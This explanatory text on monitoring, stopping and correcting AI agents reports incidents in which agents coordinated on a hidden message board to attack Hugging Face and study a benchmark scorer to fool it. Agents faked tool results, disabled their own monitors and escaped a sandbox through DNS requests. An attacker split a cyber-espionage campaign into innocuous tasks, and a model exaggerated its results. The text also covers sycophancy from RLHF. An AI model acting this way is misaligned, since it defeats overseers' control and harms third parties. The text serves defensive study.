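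Group-level signals therefore existed two months before the attack, and people saw some of them. On 27 June the responders identified the message board, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't realise the board existed or understand its significance when they repaired the server in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

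Stopping the June evaluation might not have been enough to prevent the attack. In July, after OpenAI had closed the routes that earlier agents had used, new agents built another board on a rebuilt server. OpenAI had trained some of them during the weeks when the first board was open, so they may already have learned to look for one. Preventing the attack probably required someone to recognise the agents' coordination as the problem, not only the flaws in the server.

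A count of unauthorised messages alone could have been misleading when OpenAI reviewed a training run for a research model. The overall rate of such messages was fairly constant, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have had, rose sharply.

The Next Web reports that agents had also coordinated on a public wiki in May, and that OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether its investigators used that precedent. OpenAI now plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents, or between separate runs, a formal reason to escalate a case. It also says its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, but this claim depends on a later replay.

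### How the two companies made the connection

Nobody identified OpenAI's agents during the attack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. The alert two days later concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face.

Shared infrastructure linked OpenAI's agents to the attack Hugging Face was investigating. OpenAI's investigators found that the agents had been storing files in an account at another company, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also come across the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Each match might have had another explanation, but together they were hard to dismiss. The transcripts alone would have shown OpenAI what its agents did, but Hugging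 Face had the evidence that those actions were part of the attack it was investigating.

### How far to trust the account

OpenAI described the message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August. METR's investigation is the main outside check. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main board.

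OpenAI and METR give different accounts of the agents' goal. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that their main goal was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answers was secondary. The difference affects what a monitor should look for, because a search for copied answers would miss agents that were studying the scorer.

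METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the early warnings in May and the company's own response. It could also remove non-public information from the report. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called these terms extremely restrictive and argued that the law should require investigations of serious incidents. METR says it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions.

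The amount of text was a bigger limitation, because METR's investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and made that agent's behaviour sound more innocent than it was. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained tool results that the agents had faked, apparently in small tests. This is another reason to keep logs where agents can't alter them.

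### Keeping agents aligned with one another

Agents can cooperate well and still work against their operator. On the message board, they agreed on signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's work. Some acted as recruiters and pressed agents with little working time left to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined to help their peers. An operator needs every agent to follow the same restrictions and to put the operator's instructions above other agents' requests.

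**Shared instructions and permissions.** When one agent delegates work to another, the software should attach the user's original restrictions word for word. If each agent summarises them for the next and omits a given restriction 5 per cent of the time, that restriction will be missing after five handovers in 23 per cent of cases (1 − 0.95^5). When one agent starts another, the new agent should never receive a permission the first one lacks. Some limits have to apply to the whole group. If the shop's agent may refund £100 and starts ten helpers with the same limit, the helpers could together refund £1,000 on one order unless they share a single allowance.

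**Limits on delegation.** If every agent may start *k* others, and delegation may go *d* levels deep, the total number of agents can reach

1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*^*d*.

If each agent can start five others (*k* = 5), three levels of delegation allow 156 agents and five levels allow 3,906. A limit on depth alone doesn't prevent an agent from starting thousands of helpers directly, so the operator also needs a limit on the total. Anthropic's Managed Agents service limits the depth of delegation and the number of agents running at once. These limits wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI launched most of the agents involved separately and they found one another afterwards.

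**Checks on messages.** An agent should know who sent a message and whether the sender has the authority to give it orders. METR suggests that the agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. A monitor can read messages before they arrive and hold back any that ask an agent to exceed its task, but this adds delay and will sometimes block useful information. Operators can also give agents a way to report suspicious requests. In one case METR describes, an agent recognised that another agent's activity was malicious and refused to take part. A report from that agent could have reached staff much sooner than an analysis of the whole board.

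Banning communication altogether would give up much of the benefit of using several agents. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, which gives monitors one place to look. But it believes that this training probably taught the agents that collaboration is useful, and that they then collaborated through channels of their own. OpenAI now plans to train agents to be more careful with messages from unverified channels.

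**Inherited monitoring.** Anything an agent launches should be monitored at least as closely as the agent itself. Otherwise, work the agent moves to another program can go unmonitored, even if the agent doesn't intend to hide it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its monitoring during internal coding work (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). The company had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026).

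Small gaps in monitoring add up as agents launch other agents. If 2 per cent of launches lose their monitoring, and everything started by an unmonitored program is unmonitored too, almost 10 per cent of the fifth generation will have no monitoring (1 − 0.98^5). An instruction to keep monitoring on is a weak safeguard, since an agent can misread it. It is safer for the platform that starts programs to refuse to run any without a working monitor. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化* (2026), a Japanese report, says that OpenAI is building a similar system, which will set monitoring requirements for each type of work and automatically terminate anything that doesn't meet them. The system was still under development in late October.

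### Linking accounts

A provider that suspects people of splitting misuse across accounts has to work out which accounts belong together. Shared payment cards, devices, network addresses and unusual phrases are all evidence of a link, but some are much stronger evidence than others. The provider can judge the strength of each by comparing how often accounts run by the same people share it with how often unrelated accounts do.

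In this illustration, one pair of accounts in a million has a common operator.

| What the two accounts share | Pairs with a common operator | Unrelated pairs | Chance of a common operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.06% |
| Payment card | 40% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 29% |
| Both, if independent | 24% | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 99.6% |

The last row overstates the certainty in practice, because the two features aren't independent. A married couple may share both a card and a home network without running their accounts together. Links can also chain together. If A shares a card with B, and B shares an office network with 3,000 other people, software that joins every linked pair will put all of them in one group. Even when accounts do have a common operator, the provider still needs evidence that their combined requests serve a harmful purpose. Under Private Safety Processing,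 OpenAI's staff have less information for judging that purpose.

Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a well-known case of misuse. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic, the group targeted about 30 organisations, got into a small number of them, and had Claude do 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

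The attackers posed as employees of a security firm and divided the campaign into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic could recognise the operation only by looking at those tasks together. It also found that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, which limited what the attackers could achieve without checking its work.

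Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as autonomous or as novel as Anthropic claimed. Others, including Kevin Beaumont, criticised the report for leaving out indicators of compromise (the addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces that defenders normally share after an attack). The report also gives little detail on how Anthropic connected the accounts. OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed that they were investigating the same attack by comparing traces of this kind. Without these traces, other companies couldn't search their records for GTG-1002, and outsiders couldn't check whether Anthropic had linked the right accounts.

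## Pausing, restricting and reversing a system's actions

Once staff judge that an alert is real, they have to decide how far to restrict the system, often before they know what caused the problem. The harm continues if they restrict it too little, but tighter restrictions than necessary interrupt service for people who have done nothing wrong.

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Cost if the alarm was false |
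|---|---|---|
| Ask a person to confirm the next action | One doubtful action that the user may have wanted | A short wait, and less attention for the next request |
| Slow the agent down | An unusual rate of actions without a clear breach | Late work |
| Remove a tool | Misuse of that tool, such as refunds above the limit | Tasks that need the tool fail |
| Isolate the agent from networks and other agents | Signs that it is reaching other systems | Jobs elsewhere wait for its results |
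| Pause it and keep its state | A likely breach of an important boundary | Idle machines and half-finished changes |
| Stop it and end the task | A confirmed breach, or attempts to get round milder limits | All unsaved work |
| Withdraw the model | The same serious fault across many tasks or customers | Every customer loses the service |

The threshold for alerting someone, *A*/(*A* + *M*), also applies here, where *A* is the cost of a mistaken response and *M* is the harm a correct one would prevent. Suppose pausing a research job wastes £300 of computing, stopping it loses £5,000 of work, and either would prevent £30,000 of damage. Pausing is worthwhile if the probability of a real problem is above about 1 per cent, but stopping is worthwhile only if it is above about 14 per cent. A pause also leaves the decision open. For example, OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model pauses it so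 that the user can decide whether to continue.

Slowing an agent down gives people time to investigate. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions during a half-hour review, but only 30 if the operator limits it to one a minute. Slowing the agent is little help if its next action could be the harmful one.

Machines are easiest to isolate when no customers depend on them. According to OpenAI's account of outside cyber evaluations, UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 and found that a model had used real accounts and services outside its test range. It stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

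Resuming a paused system can also cause problems. In one incident OpenAI describes, a protective circuit breaker had paused some of the software that assigns computers to models, while other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and disrupted several models for about 30 minutes. An operator who pauses an agent should therefore recheck its queued actions before letting them run.

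After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then examined each workload separately before letting it resume. It prioritised moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments, since a broad pause also delays the research meant to make models safer.

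### How carefully people approve actions

Asking for confirmation helps only if somebody reads the request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, who had fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions.

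Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but the finding doesn't show that they catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32 per cent) or because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17 per cent). Also, someone who has turned off approval requests can object only by interrupting, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

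Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests out of habit after seeing many of them. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, but most commands are harmless, so this rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode, which uses a classifier to check each tool call instead of asking the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

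The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier rejected would have raised the number of dangerous commands blocked from 937 to 943.

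The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and they might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and its article doesn't include the number of harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), which describes itself as the first independent evaluation of auto mode, tested 253 actions in tasks whose permitted scope was deliberately vague. It found that auto mode missed a significantly larger share of dangerous actions than the 17 per cent Anthropic had reported for real traffic, particularly because some file edits went unchecked. Vague tasks are harder to judge than ordinary ones, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

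People may also become less thorough when they review finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The 400 reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of submissions in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the later half. They made 22 per cent fewer comments on particular lines of code in the tenth of reviews where they had the most experience than in the tenth where they had the least. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

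Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this pattern better than justified trust does. However, they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved, and the drop in comments doesn't settle the question because better code would also draw fewer comments. They suggest rotating reviewers and adding a second check for long runs of approvals by the same person.

Users may pay more attention when they are asked to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Frequent requests also take up time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or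 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking the user. This limits how often the agent can try to get round a block, but returns the decision to someone who may approve without reading. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### Rules that a program can check

Runtime verification checks each event in a running system against a formal rule. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) divides it into instrumentation and a monitor. Instrumentation records what the system does, and the monitor compares the record with the rule and gives a verdict. The verdict can trigger a fallback, such as blocking the action. Engineers use the method in aviation, spacecraft and semi-autonomous vehicles.

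Consider the rule "no deletion without prior approval", where each approval covers one deletion. For every item *x* and time *t*, it can be written as

delete(*x*, *t*) ⇒ there is an *s* < *t* with approve(*x*, *s*), and no delete(*x*, *u*) with *s* < *u* < *t*.

To enforce this, the monitor only has to keep a list of items approved for deletion. It adds an item when a person approves it and removes the item when the agent deletes it.

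| Event | Verdict | Approved list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves deleting "old logs" | None needed | old logs |
| The agent tries to delete "old logs" | Allow | Empty |
| The agent tries to delete "customers" | Block | Empty |
| The agent tries to delete a new "old logs" | Block | Empty |

The monitor doesn't need to infer the agent's intent, and the agent can't change the result by arguing. But the monitor can only check events that the instrumentation recognises. If the agent overwrites the customer file with a blank one, the data is lost but the log shows no deletion. The contents may also change after approval, for example if another program moves customer records into "old logs". Storing a fingerprint of the contents with the approval, using a hash function like the one that protects the log, would expose that change.

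Many requirements for a language model have no such formula. For example, whether a reply meets the requirement "Don't mislead the customer about the refund" depends on what the customer already knows and how they will read the reply. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that deep-learning systems generally need surrogates, measurable signs that a requirement may have failed. One surrogate is a classifier's estimate that a message is misleading, but a program can misclassify a message even if it applies the threshold to that estimate perfectly.

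### Handing control to something simpler

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a capable but hard-to-verify controller with a simpler one that engineers trust. The capable controller normally runs the system, but a monitor switches to the simpler one before the system reaches a state from which the simpler one could not keep it safe. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller was based on the control laws of the older 747.

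Suppose an AI system steers a warehouse robot with a top speed *v* of 4 metres a second. The trusted controller can only brake, slowing the robot by *a* = 2 metres a second every second, and the monitor checks the distance to the wall every *T* = 0.5 seconds. It has to hand over when that distance falls to

*vT* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 2 + 4 = 6 metres.

The first part is the distance the robot can travel before the next check, and the second is its braking distance. Engineers can show that the robot will stop before the wall without understanding the AI system, as long as they can trust the speed limit, the brakes, the distance sensor and the monitor.

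This works because the robot has a measurable distance from danger and a simple action that makes it safe. An agent negotiating a contract has neither. No sensor measures how close the agent is to making a damaging promise, and if it stops replying halfway through, the other side may take its last message as an agreement. A trusted program that could finish the negotiation safely would no longer be simple, because it would have to understand the contract.

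Both ideas work better at the boundary between a language model and its tools. The online shop's payment software can enforce the £100 refund limit exactly, even though the shop can't prove that its agent will always be honest. If the agent reaches the limit, the software can switch it to a mode in which it can read orders but must pass payments to a person. These controls protect the shop's money but don't make the agent's messages more truthful.

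### A stop that the agent can't reach

A stop command inside the agent's own program depends on the agent to carry it out. A stuck agent may never reach the command, and one that prioritizes finishing its task may delete the command or start a copy of itself without it. This can also happen unintentionally. For example, an agent told to close unnecessary programs could close the one meant to stop it.

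The stopping software therefore needs to run on a separate machine, under an account that the agent can't use. It also has to be able to stop everything the agent has started. A sensible order is to block new launches, cancel the agent's passwords, cut its network connections, and then end its programs and any programs those have started. If the software ended the agent's main program first, a helper program could restart it.

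Access that expires automatically protects against a broken connection between the control software and an agent. The control software can give the agent passwords that work for five minutes and renew them as long as nothing is wrong. If the agent blocks the control software's messages, it loses access within five minutes. However, a crash in the control software will also stop every healthy agent.

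Even an external stop works only if someone or something triggers it. Bengio and colleagues list interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents, and an incident at OpenAI shows why an operator needs both.

### From alert to stop on 20 September 2026

OpenAI was training a model to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. The model's search tool didn't find enough information, and the training environment blocked normal internet access. But the model found that it could still send messages out through the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. It used DNS requests to ask an outside chatbot for the capital of France and received the answer "Paris". It then sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from its task. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish report based on OpenAI's account, describes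 the incident.

| Time | Event | Minutes since the first outside reply |
|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The agent receives a reply from outside | 0 |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises a top-priority alert | 12 |
| 10:05 | A person opens the alert | 15 |
| 12:34 | The run stops | 164 |

The monitoring system and the person who opened the alert both acted quickly, but 149 of the 164 minutes passed after the alert was opened. An agent that acts every five seconds could take almost 1,800 more actions in that time. Business Today reports the detection and the response three minutes later but omits the delay in stopping the run, which makes the episode look like a success.

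According to the Israeli news site Srugim, an automatic mechanism for stopping suspicious training runs didn't work as expected, and a member of staff eventually stopped the run by hand. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were supposed to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If the 30 minutes began with the alert, the deadline was 10:32, and the run continued for another two hours. Raj reports that a decision to stop a research job now takes effect within 35 seconds, which suggests that reaching the decision takes longer than carrying it out.

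The Romanian Mediafax report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* describes one way such decisions can go wrong. OpenAI found cases in which an agent's requests had reached outside services, but its failure to get the information it requested had been taken as evidence that it had stayed contained. To judge whether a boundary has held, responders need to check what crossed it, even if the agent gained nothing.

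OpenAI revised its response procedures, restricted DNS requests to an approved list, and added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent a repeat of the breach. It also paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. These dates come from press accounts of OpenAI's report.

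### Why stopping is not reversing

Stopping an agent prevents its next action but leaves the results of earlier ones in place. An email it has sent stays in the customer's inbox, and a password it has posted publicly is still known to anyone who copied it. Anthropic used Claude to classify almost a million tool calls made by agents through its public interface and estimated that 0.8 per cent were irreversible. If every call had the same independent chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992^100). In practice, irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain uses, such as sending emails.

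One precaution is a staged commit, in which the agent prepares a change and separate software puts it into effect later. The shop could hold refunds in a queue and cancel suspicious ones before any money moves. The hold has to last longer than detection and response take together. OpenAI's August rules aimed for an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble and a pause within 30 minutes of the alert, so a hold would have to last at least an hour. An hour would have been too short for an incident like the one on 20 September, which lasted 164 minutes.

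For changes that take effect immediately, the software can keep an undo stack, a list of instructions for reversing each action. It has to carry out these instructions starting with the most recent. Suppose an agent raises the price of a kettle from £30 to £40 and then takes 10 per cent off, leaving it at £36. The stack contains "set the price to £30" and then "divide by 0.9". Carrying out the latest instruction first returns the price to £40 and then to £30, whereas carrying out the earliest first would set it to £30 and then wrongly raise it to £33.33.

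Some actions can't be fully reversed. A shop that has already paid a fraudulent refund can only ask for the money back. Version-control software keeps earlier versions of a program, but an agent that uses it to discard uncommitted changes (those not yet saved there) may destroy the only copy. Anthropic's auto mode now shows its classifier whether a project has uncommitted changes before the agent runs such a command.

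Restoring a complete earlier copy of a system avoids having to undo actions in the right sequence, but it can destroy other people's work. If the shop restores last night's database to undo an agent's mistake, it will also lose this morning's genuine orders. It should save the current state first so that it can recover those orders and investigators can see what the agent did.

### Faults that survive in memory

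An agent with long-term memory can repeat a mistake after the operator has reversed its actions. Suppose the shop's agent makes an exception for a customer who returns a kettle after 45 days, then writes in its notes that the shop accepts returns for 60 days. Staff correct the refund and restart the agent, which reads the note and makes the same mistake with the next late return. Going back to an earlier version of the model wouldn't help, because the notes are stored outside its weights.

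Memory checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's notes saved at known times, let the operator restore the notes to how they were before a false entry. But this also removes true information recorded since the checkpoint, such as a customer's new address. If each note records its source and the earlier notes it relied on, the operator can remove only the false entry and anything the agent derived from it. The software can keep doubtful notes where the agent can't read them until someone has checked them.

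Accumulated memory can also cause drift even if every entry is true. Suppose the agent gives unhappy customers vouchers averaging £5 and sets each amount by consulting its notes on past cases. If the notes record generous vouchers slightly more often than small ones, the average might rise by 2 per cent a week. The rise would be 10p in the first week, but after a year the average would be £14. A monitor that compared each week only with the previous one could easily miss this, so the operator also needs to compare against a fixed checkpoint.

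To find out whether memory is the cause, the operator can give the same test cases to two otherwise identical copies of the agent, one with its current notes and one with the notes from the checkpoint. If only the first copy offers £14, the current notes are the cause. If both do, the cause is something else, and restoring the old notes won't fix the problem.

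## Correcting a model's behaviour after release

If an agent repeats its mistake after the operator has restored its memory, the operator has to correct the agent's instructions, the filters around the model or the model itself. These corrections differ in how soon they take effect, how much behaviour they change and what they can damage.

### Five ways to correct a model

| Correction | Typical time | What it reaches | Main risk |
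|---|---|---|---|
| Change the standing instructions | Minutes to hours | Every conversation that uses them | The model ignores the new line or applies it too widely |
| Update a classifier | Hours to days | Only the text that the classifier checks | More false alarms, while the model keeps its fault |
| Steer the activations | Hours, if engineers already have a suitable direction | Every reply from the steered model | Side effects on other behaviour |
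| Return to an earlier version | Minutes to a day | Everything the update changed | The old version's faults come back |
| Retrain the model | Hours to months | The model's behaviour in general | Forgetting, and new faults that tests miss |

Suppose the online shop's agent starts telling customers that their refund is on its way before the payment tool has confirmed it. Within the hour, the shop can add an instruction to wait for confirmation. It can also have a classifier hold any message that promises a refund when the log contains no successful payment. Both corrections cover only refunds, so the agent may still make the same mistake about replacement parcels. Retraining could teach it the general habit of checking before promising, but would change weights that the agent also uses for everything else.

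Because instructions are easy to change, operators may test them too lightly. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic instructed Claude Code to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more detail. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, the line was meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy. InfoQ reports that it also lowered quality on the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the line did harm in combination with other changes to the instructions, an effect that a test of the line alone could miss. The company removed the line after four days. Every change to these instructions must now pass a broad set of tests for each model, and more of Anthropic's staff will use the same version of Claude Code as its customers.

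Steering a model's activations requires no training, but it requires access to them and a direction that changes the behaviour. The hallucination probes described earlier didn't provide such a direction. A direction that works may still have side effects. For example, one that reduces flattery could make a model less likely to agree with users who are right.

Rolling back to an earlier version works well when an update caused the problem and the operator can still run the old version. The operator should also restore the instructions, classifiers and tool settings that it tested with that version. A rollback can't fix a fault that the model has had since its first release, and it may reopen security holes that the update closed.

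### Turning an incident into a test

Reliability engineers have a standard cycle for learning from faults, called a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Pan and colleagues apply it to AI systems, where a repair can mean retraining the model, revising a policy or tightening a permission. For the shop's premature promises, the cycle could go as follows:

1. An investigator confirms the incident and records the exact version of the model, instructions and tools.
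2. Engineers recreate it as a test with the same order and the same unfinished payment, after replacing the customer's personal details.
3. They write variations, such as a replacement parcel, a slow bank or a customer writing in French. They also include cases where the payment has gone through and the agent should confirm the refund.
4. They set some of these cases aside as tests and turn the rest into training examples with correct replies.
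5. They make the correction, then run the set-aside cases along with all the tests from earlier incidents.

An agent that never confirms a refund would pass a test that left out the cases where promising one is correct. If the engineers trained the model on every test case, it might pass only because it had memorised the answers.

The engineers also need to run each test many times. If the agent makes the mistake in 2 per cent of runs, a single rerun will pass 98 per cent of the time even if the correction did nothing. It takes 149 clean runs to bring the chance of such a false pass below 5 per cent (0.98^149 ≈ 0.049).

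### Releasing the correction in stages

*AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), which draws on workshops with Swedish companies and public agencies, recommends releasing a system in stages and setting in advance the threshold it must meet before each new stage. Such a threshold is harder to explain away when the results disappoint. The paper still treats the thresholds as provisional, because only real use can confirm that a system does what its owners hoped.

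In a shadow test, the new version receives copies of real requests, but customers get only the old version's replies, so the new version's mistakes don't reach them. However, customers never respond to what the new version writes, and its tool calls can't take effect, or the shop would pay refunds twice. A shadow test is therefore more informative about first replies than about long tasks.

A canary release lets the new version serve a small share of customers. Suppose 2 per cent of the shop's conversations normally end in a complaint, and a faulty correction doubles that rate. If 1 per cent of the 20,000 weekly conversations go to the new version, the shop should expect about eight complaints a week from them instead of four. Even without a fault, there would be eight or more in about one week in twenty. With 5 per cent of the traffic, the shop should expect about 40 complaints instead of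 20, and there would almost never be that many without a fault. The larger canary release would make the fault clear within a week, but would cause about 20 extra complaints in that time instead of four.

Old logs can also help engineers predict how a new version will perform. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that production systems record the probability of each action they choose, so that engineers can correct for it later. Suppose the old version offers vouchers to a random 10 per cent of unhappy customers and the new one would offer them to 50 per cent. Engineers can weight each logged case with a voucher by 5 (0.5/0.1) and each case without one by about 0.56 (0.5/0.9). If 90 per cent of customers with vouchers and 70 per cent of those without were satisfied, the estimated satisfaction rate for the new version is 80 per cent, compared with 72 per cent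 for the old one. The method works for choices between a few options, but it can't evaluate an action that the old version never took.

### Learning from live feedback

An operator can train the model continually on how users respond to it, instead of waiting for incidents. Users show their preferences when they rate replies, keep or delete the code an agent writes, or complain in their next message. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these preferences into numbers with a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply.

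*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets out the standard mathematics. If replies A and B have rewards *r*_A and *r*_B, the commonly used Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If people prefer A 73 per cent of the time, its reward is one unit higher. Let π be the probabilities that the model gives to each possible reply after training, and π_ref the probabilities before. Training tries to maximise

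E[*r*] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, as the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the new model's replies. The number β sets the cost of moving. The solution is

π = π_ref e^(*r*/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this solution π\*. The objective then equals β ln *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero when π = π\* and negative otherwise.

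Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 20 per cent of its replies, and users' ratings give each flattering reply one extra unit of reward. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the weight of flattering replies by e^(1/0.5), or about 7.39. Their new share is 0.2 × 7.39 / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8), or about 65 per cent.

| β | Multiplier | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 40% |
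| 0.5 | 7.39 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 93% |

Even a slight preference can have this effect if β is small. If users prefer the flattering reply only 55 per cent of the time, its reward is 0.2 units higher, and with β = 0.1 its share still rises to 65 per cent.

The formula assumes that training finds the best solution, but real training only approximates it. The penalty for moving also applies whether the change is an improvement or a bias. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that models trained with an explicit KL penalty score higher on the measured reward for the same distance moved, but do no better at what the designers wanted.

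### When agreement earns a higher reward

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when this makes its replies less accurate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, under the formula above, training increases sycophancy exactly when agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(*r*/β) than correcting ones. To find out how often agreement receives a higher reward than correction, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models.

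Shapira and colleagues found that replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions they tested. When they had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. A chatbot could therefore become less sycophantic overall but more sycophantic on about a third of questions.

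Strong training can also make a behaviour more common even when its average reward is lower. Suppose correcting replies score 0, while 95 per cent of flattering replies score −1 and the other 5 per cent score +3, so flattery averages −0.8. If flattering replies start at a 20 per cent share, their share falls to about 17 per cent with β = 2. With stronger training, at β = 0.5, it rises to about 84 per cent, because training favours the few replies with very high scores.

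Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with a user who is wrong. In the chatbot example, a penalty of one unit would cancel the bias and keep flattery at its original 20 per cent. Lowering flattery below that level would need a larger penalty. The method depends on detecting agreement reliably, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues proved that their penalty is the smallest change that prevents an increase in flattery, but they didn't test it in training.

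They also conjecture, but do not test, that the bias towards agreement should be stronger when the person who asks a question also rates the answer, because someone who holds a mistaken belief may rate a correction badly. This matters for live feedback because ratings from a chatbot's users nearly always come from the person who asked.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behaviour to too much weight on short-term feedback and gives few details. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May. Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem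 of a service outage.

According to the second account, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal subtracts one unit of reward from flattering replies and users' ratings add one, with β = 0.5 and 20 per cent of replies flattering at the start. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the share of flattering replies falls to 7 per cent. If the main signal has only 30 per cent, the share rises to 36 per cent. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights and describes its explanation as an early assessment.

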